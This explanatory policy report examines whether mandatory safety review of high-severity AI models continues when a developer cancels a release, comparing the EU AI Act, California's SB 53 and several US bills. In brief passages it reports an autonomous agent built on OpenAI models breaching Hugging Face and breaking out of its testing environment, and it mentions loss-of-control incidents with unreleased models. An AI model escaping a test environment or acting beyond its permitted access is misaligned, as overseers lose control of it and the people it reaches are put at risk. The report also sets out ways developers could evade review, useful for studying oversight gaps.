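# Can mandatory safety review of high-severity AI systems be waived, or lapse, when the developer withdraws?

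## What severity-based review is and how a developer can leave it

Governments and private specialists now test the most capable AI models for the harm they could do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack that no person directs. Some of this testing is voluntary. Other rules, many of them still bills, would require testing because of how much harm a model could do. Suppose that halfway through a compulsory test, a reviewer finds signs that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks. The developer then announces that it will not release the model, but keeps it on its servers, where its own engineers may go on using it. Can the reviewer continue the test?

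Whether a safety review can be waived or lapse when the developer withdraws depends largely on what triggered the review. A severity-based review is a safety review required because of the harm a system could do, whether or not the developer asks for approval. Withdrawal means that the developer leaves that review, which it can do by dropping the release or in other ways.

### Review on request and review because of danger

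In the most familiar kind of safety review, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator licenses it. If the company withdraws its application, the regulator can usually close it without much worry, because selling the drug without a licence is still illegal. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes a similar system for AI, in which an independent evaluator would have to judge whether a model is safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market.

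Severity-based review becomes mandatory when a fact about the system or the company that built it meets a legal test. There is no applicant, and the developer may want nothing from the reviewer. There is usually no ban on unreviewed systems either. The voluntary US arrangements, for example, don't stop a company from keeping an unreviewed model and running it in house, so if the review stops, no other safeguard takes over. Cancelling a release can therefore leave a gap in oversight under a severity-based system, even though it can be harmless under a licensing system.

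One regime can contain both designs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketched a sequence of requirements for large training runs. Developers would first notify the government of a run, later submit a risk assessment before starting one, and perhaps eventually need pre-approval, as they would for a rocket launch or certain high-risk biological experiments. Regulators could also decide at a "release gate" whether to authorise deployment. A developer that cancelled its release would not reach that gate, but any conditions a regulator had attached to the training run would still apply because the training had already taken place.

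### What makes a review due

Four kinds of fact can trigger a duty: the amount of computation used in training, a measured capability, the intended use, and the developer's size. Cancelling a release affects these triggers very differently.

Training computation is the crudest of the four and the hardest to escape. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, about five times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He explains that regulating by capability and risk would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after training or even deploying it, so governments use computation as a stand-in. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, adopts the same threshold and also counts the computation a developer later uses for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Announcing a withdrawal doesn't change how much computation a model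 has already taken, so a model above the threshold stays above it even when it sits unused on a server. But computation only approximates danger, and Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less effective if better algorithms let developers get the same results with less of it.

A capability trigger bases review directly on the dangerous things a model can do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold of computation, and treats the boundary as shifting with the tools and permissions people give a model. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for dangerous-capability tests before deployment and thresholds set in advance. A finding that a model can break into networks, for example, still holds if the developer cancels the release, because the model keeps that capability.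 But the duty applies only once someone has made the finding, so the incentive to leave is strongest just before then. In the opening case, the reviewer has only *signs* of a capability, and a developer that ends the testing at that point may prevent anyone from establishing that the model meets the threshold.

A developer can leave review most easily when the system's intended use is what triggers it. The EU AI Act works partly this way. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) summarises the Act as prohibiting some uses and having separate frameworks for "high-risk" and "general purpose" AI. If a developer drops its plan to sell a system for a high-risk use, the reason for that classification no longer applies. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single use to classify. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence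 in AI Regulation* describes them as closer to a service than a product, which is why the EU gave them a carve-out.

A size trigger applies review based on the developer's finances. Under the FRONTIER Act, the heaviest duties would fall on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports a lower threshold in the framework behind a draft bill circulated by the AI company Anthropic, which covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Cancelling one release would barely change these figures, and with a 36-month window, a developer could stop spending on AI and still be covered for some time. The drawback is that the trigger depends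 on the size of the company, so a model could lose coverage if it passes to a smaller one.

A law can use severity to choose which models it covers and still use release to decide when a duty falls due, as the FRONTIER Act does with its transparency reports. A frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, so a developer that never deploys the model would not owe one. The Act would also require a very large developer to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private reviewer licensed by the government, whose assessments extend to the company's internal use of its models. The IVO would have to report at least every six months, whether or not the developer releases a model.

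The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach, however, began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. On its face, the bill would not have covered the breach, even though it was as serious as if the model had been released.

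### The ways out

A developer that cancels its release, which it may do from honest caution, removes the event that triggers many rules, but it still has the model. A developer can also withdraw only its submission, perhaps intending to file it again later. This practice, known as withdraw and refile, usually restarts the reviewer's clock. Whether that helps the developer depends on whom the deadline favours. The proposed American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible extension of 30 more, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the developer could deploy if the government missed its deadline. A developer under that bill would therefore want the clock to keep running, unless it expected recommendations it disliked.

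A developer that refuses access leaves the review formally open but without the material it needs. The FRONTIER Act would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single continuing violation would therefore bring at most $365 million a year in penalties, for a company that by definition took in more than $5 billion over three years. That would hurt the smallest firms in the tier, but much richer ones might choose to pay rather than grant access. A court could also order them to comply.

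A developer can dismiss its reviewer only if it hired the reviewer, as it would with an IVO. Sexton worries that reviewers paid by the labs they audit could become rubber stamps, and the labs' power to fire them is part of that worry. The bill requires a very large developer to retain an IVO, so a company that fired one and hired no replacement would break the law. A company that switched to a friendlier IVO is a harder case. The government would already have any finished reports, since the IVO must send them to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, but it might never learn of suspicions the dismissed IVO had not yet reported.

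The remaining exits change who is responsible, or where.

- **Sale.** The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A buyer that has done neither may fall outside the definition, and a small buyer would not be in the very large tier. The bill does deal with successors in one place: an emergency order, by which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, would bind them.
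- **Moving abroad.** This achieves little while the developer still has customers in the country it left, if that country's rules apply to whoever serves them. A developer that moves *and* releases nothing gives its old regulator much less to hold on to. Belfield suggests one lever that might still reach it, which is to make access to advanced AI chips conditional on oversight.
- **Insolvency.** The duty may survive on paper while nobody has the staff or money to perform it. Meanwhile the model's weights, the file of numbers that encodes what it learned, are an asset that creditors will want sold.

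### The ways a review can end

The acts above are things a developer does, and strictly speaking, none of them ends a review. The law must then determine which of five possible endings follows.

Clearance means that the reviewer has looked at the evidence and found the risk acceptable; refusal means that the reviewer has found it unacceptable. In a waiver, someone with authority decides that the review need not take place or need not finish, without deciding whether the risk is acceptable. That person can be held responsible for the choice. A lapse also ends the review or order without a decision on safety, but it happens because a deadline passes or the legal trigger disappears, so there is no one to hold responsible for choosing to end it. In a conditional closure, the reviewer stops on terms the developer must keep, such as deleting the weights, barring internal use, or giving notice before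 work resumes.

Of the ways a review can end, a lapse is the easiest to mistake for a pass. If the NSA ran out of time under the American AI Security Act, the model could go on sale looking much like one that had passed. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could also lapse. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives limits of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary could renew only on a fresh finding. A restriction could therefore end because officials had not completed that finding, even though the model had not changed. The limits help prevent abuse of emergency powers, but an order's expiry is not evidence that the model has become safe.

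Outsiders cannot always tell how a review ended. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions. Sexton points out that the government did not explain the decision or say what changes had made the model safe. The public record he describes does not show whether lifting the restrictions was a clearance or a waiver.

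When a developer drops its release, a review duty that depended on release normally lapses without anyone having to decide. If the duty depended on the model's computation or capability, the review continues unless someone signs a waiver or a conditional closure.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

No US federal law yet requires a safety review before a developer releases an AI model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can choose to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly rules out reading this as mandatory licensing or preclearance. Companies can also submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests them by agreement, and Sexton says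 labs "can walk away at any time".

The bills that would change this have made little progress. Members introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, and it went to committee. A September copy of LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action after its referral to committee on 23 July. Trahan's office released a revised outline on 19 November, but a week later Broadband Breakfast could find no new bill text. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes bipartisan interest and uncertain timing, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of any effort after the midterm elections as still unclear. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new members take their seats in January expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

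The states have gone further, though not towards compulsory outside review before release. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a law that trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The paper counts the New York and Illinois frameworks among those SB 53 inspired. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three laws under the headings of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. WXXI News reported in October that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

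*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an Americans for Responsible Innovation paper advocating stricter rules, objects that California's law lets a company discard a safety commitment by publishing an updated policy. The company does not have to withdraw its model to do this.

| Regime | Legal status, December 2026 | Trigger | Does withdrawal end the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
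| EU AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages | Intended use, or status as a general-purpose model; most duties begin at first supply on the EU market | Mostly yes, if the developer withdraws before first supply |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Training computation above 10^26 operations | Not the framework and incident-reporting duties, which rest on the developer |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Both enacted; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier models, broadly on California's pattern | Probably as in California |
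| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Training computation above 10^26 operations, with further duties by developer size | It removes the release report but not the ongoing outside assessment of very large developers |
| US testing by CAISI | Voluntary | The developer's agreement | Yes |

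## The view that review is a condition of release and ends when the release is dropped

On this view, a safety review exists to decide whether a system may be released to the public. Once the developer decides not to release it, nothing is left to decide, so the reviewer should stop. The EU AI Act, now in force, is the main law built on this idea, though not a pure example of it. In the United States, the idea appears in several Senate bills, none of which has become law.

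### The case for stopping the review

The simplest argument is that an unreleased product doesn't reach anyone. Software that ranks job applicants does its damage when an employer uses it, so a version the developer has shelved doesn't harm applicants. EU legislators wrote this reasoning into Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. They explain in Recital 25 that the Act should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research. Many prototypes never become products, and if the law required a full review of every one, much of reviewers' work would go to systems that developers were about to discard. The argument is weaker for a model that can attack outside computers during testing, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face breach.

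Another argument for this view is that ending the review gives developers a reason to cancel dangerous releases. Suppose a developer learns halfway through a review that its model gives real help with making a pathogen. Everyone should want it to cancel the release. If cancelling also ends the review, the developer saves staff time and avoids a damaging finding. If the review continues regardless, it spends the time and faces the finding either way, so it may as well carry on with the release and hope to pass.

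The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would fine a provider at least $100,000 for each day that its model is commercially available in violation of the bill's testing rule, so withdrawing the model would stop the fine from growing. But a provider that only withdrew its model would still be in breach. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to comply, which would require both withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access to it.

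The incentive argument also depends on the assumption that a cancelled model is safe. If the developer keeps using the model internally, ending the review rewards the developer for moving the risk inside the company.

The shortage of reviewers is a more practical concern. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up conformity-assessment frameworks, according to the second recital of the amending law, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. This is good evidence that Europe couldn't yet review everything the Act covers, but it doesn't show that cancelled models are the right ones to skip. A government with few reviewers should presumably assign them to the most dangerous models first, and some of those may be unreleased.

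Finally, a compulsory review exposes trade secrets. Warner's July bill would require a provider to make available the model's weights, along with the configuration files and software needed to run it, and anyone who copied these would have the model. A developer preparing a launch can accept that risk because it expects revenue from the product, but one that has cancelled its launch would take the risk for no revenue. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports similar industry complaints about the FRONTIER Act's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements".

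Legislators have usually responded to this worry with secrecy rules. The July bill would let its new risk board discuss proprietary information in closed session and would restrict what outside researchers could publish. The AI Act imposes confidentiality duties on the authorities that receive a developer's documents. Secrecy rules don't remove the risk, since each extra copy of the weights is another copy to steal. Still, the trade-secret argument supports careful handling, such as testing on the developer's premises, more clearly than ending the review.

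The first of these arguments matters most. If an unreleased model exposes nobody to harm, reviewing it would waste scarce reviewers' time and needlessly put its secrets at risk. If it does expose people to harm, the other three arguments are reasons to design the review well rather than drop it.

### What the AI Act exempts before release

The Act depends on two events that it defines. *Placing on the market* means supplying a system or model on the EU market for the first time in the course of business, whether or not the company charges for it. *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for its first use, to a customer or for the company's own use.

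Putting a system into service includes putting it to "own use", so a bank that builds a credit-scoring system and runs it only on its own customers is subject to the rules even if it never sells the software. But the Act applies the concept of putting into service only to AI *systems*. For general-purpose *models*, on which developers build such systems, it refers only to placing on the market. A company that trains such a model and keeps it therefore has a better argument that the rules don't apply.

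Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows providers to test certain high-risk systems outside the laboratory before release if they follow a plan that the national authority has approved. A provider that suspends or abandons the test must notify the authority and report the final outcome. This conflicts with a purely release-based view, under which stopping early would end review rather than create a duty to report.

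### High-risk systems and their certificates

Before a provider places a high-risk system on the market or puts it into service, the system must pass a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. This obligation does not apply yet. It was originally due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second, which gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

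Even then, most of these systems will have no outside review for a provider to withdraw from. Under Article 43, providers of nearly all Annex III systems assess their own systems. The exception is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. A provider of a biometric system that has fully applied the official technical standards may either assess the system itself or hire a *notified body*, a private or public organisation that a member state has approved to do the work. If it hasn't, or if no standards exist, it must use a notified body. Annex I products go through whatever assessment their own product law requires.

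If a provider cancels the release while a notified body is halfway through its assessment, Article 43 doesn't require anyone to finish it, because the assessment is a condition of supplying the system. If the provider later changes its mind, it needs a completed assessment before it can supply the system. This part of the Act works like drug licensing, so the arrangement seems sensible for most systems.

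The weakness of this view is that the next reviewer may not learn about the abandoned review. Article 45 requires a notified body to tell its supervising national authority about any certificate it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. It must also tell other notified bodies about certificates it has refused or withdrawn, and give those doing similar work relevant information about negative results. These duties all apply after the notified body has reached a decision. Article 45 doesn't mention a provider that retracts its application before then, so a company that expects a refusal can pull out and leave the body with no refusal to report.

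The Act makes it somewhat harder to try again with another notified body. Under Annex VII, an applicant must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body. A company that moved its file unchanged to a more lenient body would have trouble signing this honestly, but it could change the system first and argue that the application was no longer the same.

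EU law on medical devices closes this gap more directly. Article 53 of the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to inform the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application before the body has decided on it. It also requires a manufacturer applying to a new body to disclose the earlier withdrawal. The AI Act could have copied these requirements without making anyone finish an abandoned review.

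Under Article 44, certificates also expire, after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, and renewal requires reassessment. If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. A provider that has stopped selling a system may let the certificate expire.

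### Models with systemic risk

The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models depart further from the release-based view. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, so these rules still apply.

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having *systemic risk* if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. Some concern the model itself, including its size, the kinds of input it takes and its benchmark results. Others concern its number of users, and the annex presumes a large market impact at 10,000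 registered business users in the EU. Cancelling a release would weaken only a designation based on users.

Article 52 then requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that the model will do so. If a developer plans a 90-day training run that uses 3 × 10^25 operations at a constant rate, the model will cross the threshold on day 30. The developer knows this before day 1 because it has already bought or reserved the computing power, so it may have to notify the Commission before training has properly begun and many months before any launch. According to Recital 112, training on this scale takes so much planning that providers can know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and early notice helps the Commission's AI Office prepare for the model's arrival.

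If the developer notifies the Commission and then cancels the release in month six, Article 52 gives it no procedure for withdrawing the notification on that ground. A provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the argument must concern the model's characteristics. If the Commission has designated the model itself, the provider can request reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. A cancelled launch might count as a new reason, but it would be hard to argue that it made the model less capable.

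After notification, the provider has continuing duties. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before placing the model on the market. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as from its release or use.

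The Act doesn't fully resolve the conflict between Article 2(8), which exempts development before release, and Article 55, which covers risks from development. One way to reconcile them is to read the Act as requiring a company to manage development risks for any model it eventually releases, but imposing no obligations for a model it never releases. The definition of a provider supports this reading, since it is usually interpreted to mean someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market. But on the same reading, a company that had never released anything wouldn't even have to give the early notification, which would defeat much of the notification's purpose.

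Both sides can cite Recital 97. It exempts a model that a company develops and uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to serving third parties and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 lean towards wide coverage. They count a model's life from the start of its main training run and treat internal use that is essential to a commercial service as placing the model on the market. A developer that used a cancelled model to write the code for its commercial products might well fall within that description, though one that used it only for research probably wouldn't. Recitals and guidelines don't bind the courts, so the question will stay open until a court decides it.

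### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out in detail how a provider can comply with these articles. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that signs the safety and security chapter commits to assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including development before release. It must adopt a safety framework within weeks of notifying the Commission and run lighter evaluations at points it sets in advance, such as when training reaches a given amount of computation. It also agrees to report serious incidents, with shorter deadlines for more serious harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares this approach to reporting with California's.

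The security commitment is the most useful part when a release is cancelled. The signatory has to protect a model against theft until it has either securely deleted the model's weights or published them for anyone to download, so shelving the model does not end the obligation. But the signatory has to submit its full safety report only when it places the model on the market, so the AI Office may never receive the most informative document if the release is cancelled.

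The Code can't extend the Act's scope, however. If a court decided that Article 2(8) exempts a model that never reaches the market, the lifecycle commitments for that model would not be legally binding.

### What is left when a provider cancels

The timing of a cancellation matters more than the reason for it. A company might stop before anyone in the EU has received the system, partway through a staged launch, or after a full release. The law treats the last two almost identically, because a system is placed on the market when it is first supplied. A company that gives its model to five European customers and then cancels the wider launch has already placed it on the market.

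| Duty | Cancelled before first supply | Cancelled during a staged launch | Withdrawn after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk assessment, Articles 43 to 45 (duties start December 2027 or August 2028) | No duty to finish, and no report of a retracted application | The provider needed a finished assessment before the first customer | The provider still keeps records for ten years, reports serious incidents and corrects or recalls systems in use |
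| Notification of a model with systemic risk, Article 52 | Can already be due; cancelling doesn't retract it | Already due | Stands |
| Documentation and EU representative, Articles 53 and 54 | Not owed for a model that never reaches the market | Owed | The representative keeps the documents for ten years from market placement |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security, Article 55 | Disputed | Owed | The article sets no end date |
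| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Lifecycle and security commitments, but no full safety report | Full safety report due | Security commitment lasts until the provider deletes or publishes the weights |

Two transitional rules complicate this. Providers that placed general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a provider that retires an old model before then will probably never have to document it. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the new rules begin, the Act covers it only if the provider later changes its design significantly. In both cases, the release date can free a provider from a duty even though the system is as risky as a newer one.

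### Senate bills that count back from release

The nearest American equivalent is a bill that the Senate declined to pass on 29 September 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* identifies it as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, sponsored by the Democrats Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), frontier developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release.

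Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Cruz argued that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Warner may have more influence in the next Congress, as Crowell & Moring names him as a possible chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

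A deadline that counts back from release moves when the release date moves and disappears if the release is cancelled. If a developer planned to release a model on 1 June, the board would need access by 17 April. If the developer moved the launch to 1 September, the deadline would move to 18 July. If it cancelled on 1 April, the duty to give access would never fall due. An indefinite delay would have the same effect, so the developer wouldn't have to announce a cancellation.

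A cancellation on 1 May is a harder case because the board already has access. The bill's exact terms would determine whether the board could keep that access and finish its work, and Roll Call reports no rule for a dropped release. In Roll Call's account, the bill's other main duties don't depend on a launch date. Developers would have to put safety plans in place and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

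Warner's separate July bill contains such a deadline. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists it as S. 5061, with the status of introduced. The bill defines a frontier model by severity, as one that shows, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. But its testing duty depends on release, as the FRONTIER Act's transparency reports do. A provider must give the NSA access at least 21 days before introducing the model into commerce.

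The bill's testing section also has no provision for a release that the developer drops on day 10 of the 21. It doesn't require the NSA to finish testing or return the weights. The bill doesn't set a pass mark either, and the NSA's security guidance would be voluntary, so a developer that received worrying guidance could still go ahead once it had met the access and registration requirements. The developer therefore has little to gain by withdrawing early, except keeping its weights to itself.

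Cruz has been working on a different bill with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had not published the text by 14 September. That power would not affect a model whose developer isn't releasing it. The draft would also impose a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, which could apply before release, depending on how the final text defines a product.

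### Models that are used but never released

The main objection to this view is that developers use models they haven't released. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". They complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. If they are right, ending review when the release is dropped exempts the models that outsiders know least about.

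A defender of release-based review can accept this and still keep the view, replying that release review deals with one risk and separate duties can deal with internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a House draft, the Great American AI Act, that divides duties this way. Developers would publish a transparency report when they deployed a new model, and reports of catastrophic risks from a large developer's own use of its models would go through a separate confidential channel.

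California already has such a channel. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and this duty continues if they cancel a release. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about.

The proposed FRONTIER Act goes further. It defines "deploy" in terms of making a model available to third parties, but its definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control, either of which can happen to a model that no customer has used. Its emergency orders could also restrict internal use, but only if the Secretary of Commerce found that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. That standard is hard to meet when a model's review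 has stopped halfway, because the evidence of danger might have come from the unfinished part.

So the reply works for information but much less well for testing. A summary under SB 53 describes what the developer found when it examined its own model, and a less thorough developer would have less to summarise. An incident report arrives after something has gone wrong. Neither gives an independent tester access to a model that the company has decided to keep unreleased.

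Some proposals would combine release review with testing that doesn't depend on a launch. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes an October outline from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The outline calls for independent audits before release and continuous testing by government and outside experts, and developers would have to give both groups the access they need. A developer that cancelled a launch would avoid the audit. It might still face the testing, depending on whether Congress defined covered models by their capabilities or by their availability outside the company.

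## The view that review follows the danger and the developer cannot end it

Cancelling the launch of a model dangerous enough to need a safety review doesn't make the model any safer, so on this view the review should continue until someone other than the developer decides that it can stop. No US law in force goes that far. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, but Congress has not passed it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted narrower laws whose main duties rest on the developer, so cancelling a launch doesn't remove those duties.

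### Why the developer should not decide

A developer has a direct interest in what its reviewer finds, so it should not decide whether the review is completed. This principle is hardly controversial in other areas, such as taxation, where a taxpayer can't end an audit by asking for the tax return back.

American courts apply a similar rule to lawsuits. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a case about a company that had discharged too much mercury into a river, the Supreme Court held that a defendant can't make a case moot just by stopping the conduct that led to it. The defendant must also show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to start again. Otherwise, a company could stop just before the judgment, get the case dismissed, and start again. A developer that cancels a launch but keeps the model is in much the same position, because it can change its mind at any time.

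Withdrawal is also evidence that a model may be dangerous, since the developer usually sees bad test results before anyone else does. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and developers withdraw half of the dangerous ones but only 5% of the 900 safe ones. The withdrawn group would contain 50 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so more than half would be dangerous, compared with a tenth of all the models. Ending review on withdrawal would then exempt the group in which dangerous models are more common. These percentages are invented, but the argument holds as long as developers are somewhat more likely to withdraw a model when its tests go badly. If they withdrew safe and dangerous models at the same rate, a withdrawal would be no evidence either way.

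Review is voluntary in the US today, so the developer alone decides whether it happens. Sexton thinks the country would never accept that freedom in other sectors with potential safety threats. His proposal only partly supports the view that a developer cannot end review, because its central requirement is a verdict before launch. But he also wants evaluations throughout a model's development and after its release. If Congress made those compulsory, a developer couldn't escape them by cancelling the launch.

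In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies made the broader demand that advanced models and AI development itself undergo mandatory, independent evaluation, with binding safety standards that the government sets. They argued that voluntary commitments extend only as far as the companies allow. The letter doesn't discuss withdrawal, but a duty to evaluate development would begin long before launch, so it would already apply if the developer cancelled the launch.

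Erin Houchin, the Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in the July announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She was apparently referring to the Hugging Face breach, and she argued that such incidents shouldn't be kept secret.

A review that nobody can end ties up scarce reviewers, and a developer that cancelled out of caution may feel punished for doing so. But this view requires only that someone other than the developer decide when the review ends. After a cancellation, a reviewer could drop its questions about misuse by the public and keep those about internal use and theft. An official could close the review once the developer had deleted the model's weights.

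A harder worry is that a government could misuse a permanent power over unreleased research. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by dividing oversight between private reviewers, who would continuously examine the largest developers but could not stop them, and the Secretary of Commerce, who could stop a developer only in an emergency and for short periods.

### What the FRONTIER Act would still require after a cancelled launch

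The U.S. House of Representatives record for the bill, H.R. 9925, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill's July text makes different duties depend on different facts, so cancelling a launch would remove only some of those duties.

The duty to publish a transparency report would lapse most completely, since it depends on deployment. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. A developer could let a dozen outside teams test a model, cancel the launch because of what they found, and never publish a report on it. If the developer instead cancelled the public release but supplied the model to a customer under secrecy obligations for national security reasons, it could delay publication. It would still have to send the report, by the time of that confidential launch, to the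 Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run most of the scheme.

Several other duties don't depend on deployment. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would need a written safety framework for all its frontier models. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally and whether to deploy it, and an outside auditor would check compliance every year. At least every three months, the developer would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another reasonable schedule.

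The bill would give every frontier developer, whatever its size, 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once the developer had good reason to believe one had occurred. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill makes no exception for loss of control during a test, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable if the model was above the computation threshold.

The heaviest duty, the ongoing IVO assessment of *very large* developers, would also continue. The IVO must report at least every six months and can choose to report more often, so the developer can't space out the reports to suit its plans. After receiving a report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it will do about any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary the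 key findings and the IVO's opinion. If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report this to the developer and the Under Secretary.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer had fixed a problem, or monitor a significant change in risk. This is the closest thing in the bill to a power to finish an abandoned review. If a developer cancelled a launch during an assessment and moved the model to internal use, the Under Secretary could order an assessment of that change.

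These assessments would end only when the company stopped being very large. That test applies on the first day of each month and looks back over 36 months. A developer that had spent $400 million a month on AI for three years would have a total of $14.4 billion. If it then stopped all AI spending, the total would fall by $400 million a month and reach $9.6 billion after 12 months, just below the $10 billion threshold. The company could therefore owe assessments for about another year, unless its revenue fell below $5 billion sooner.

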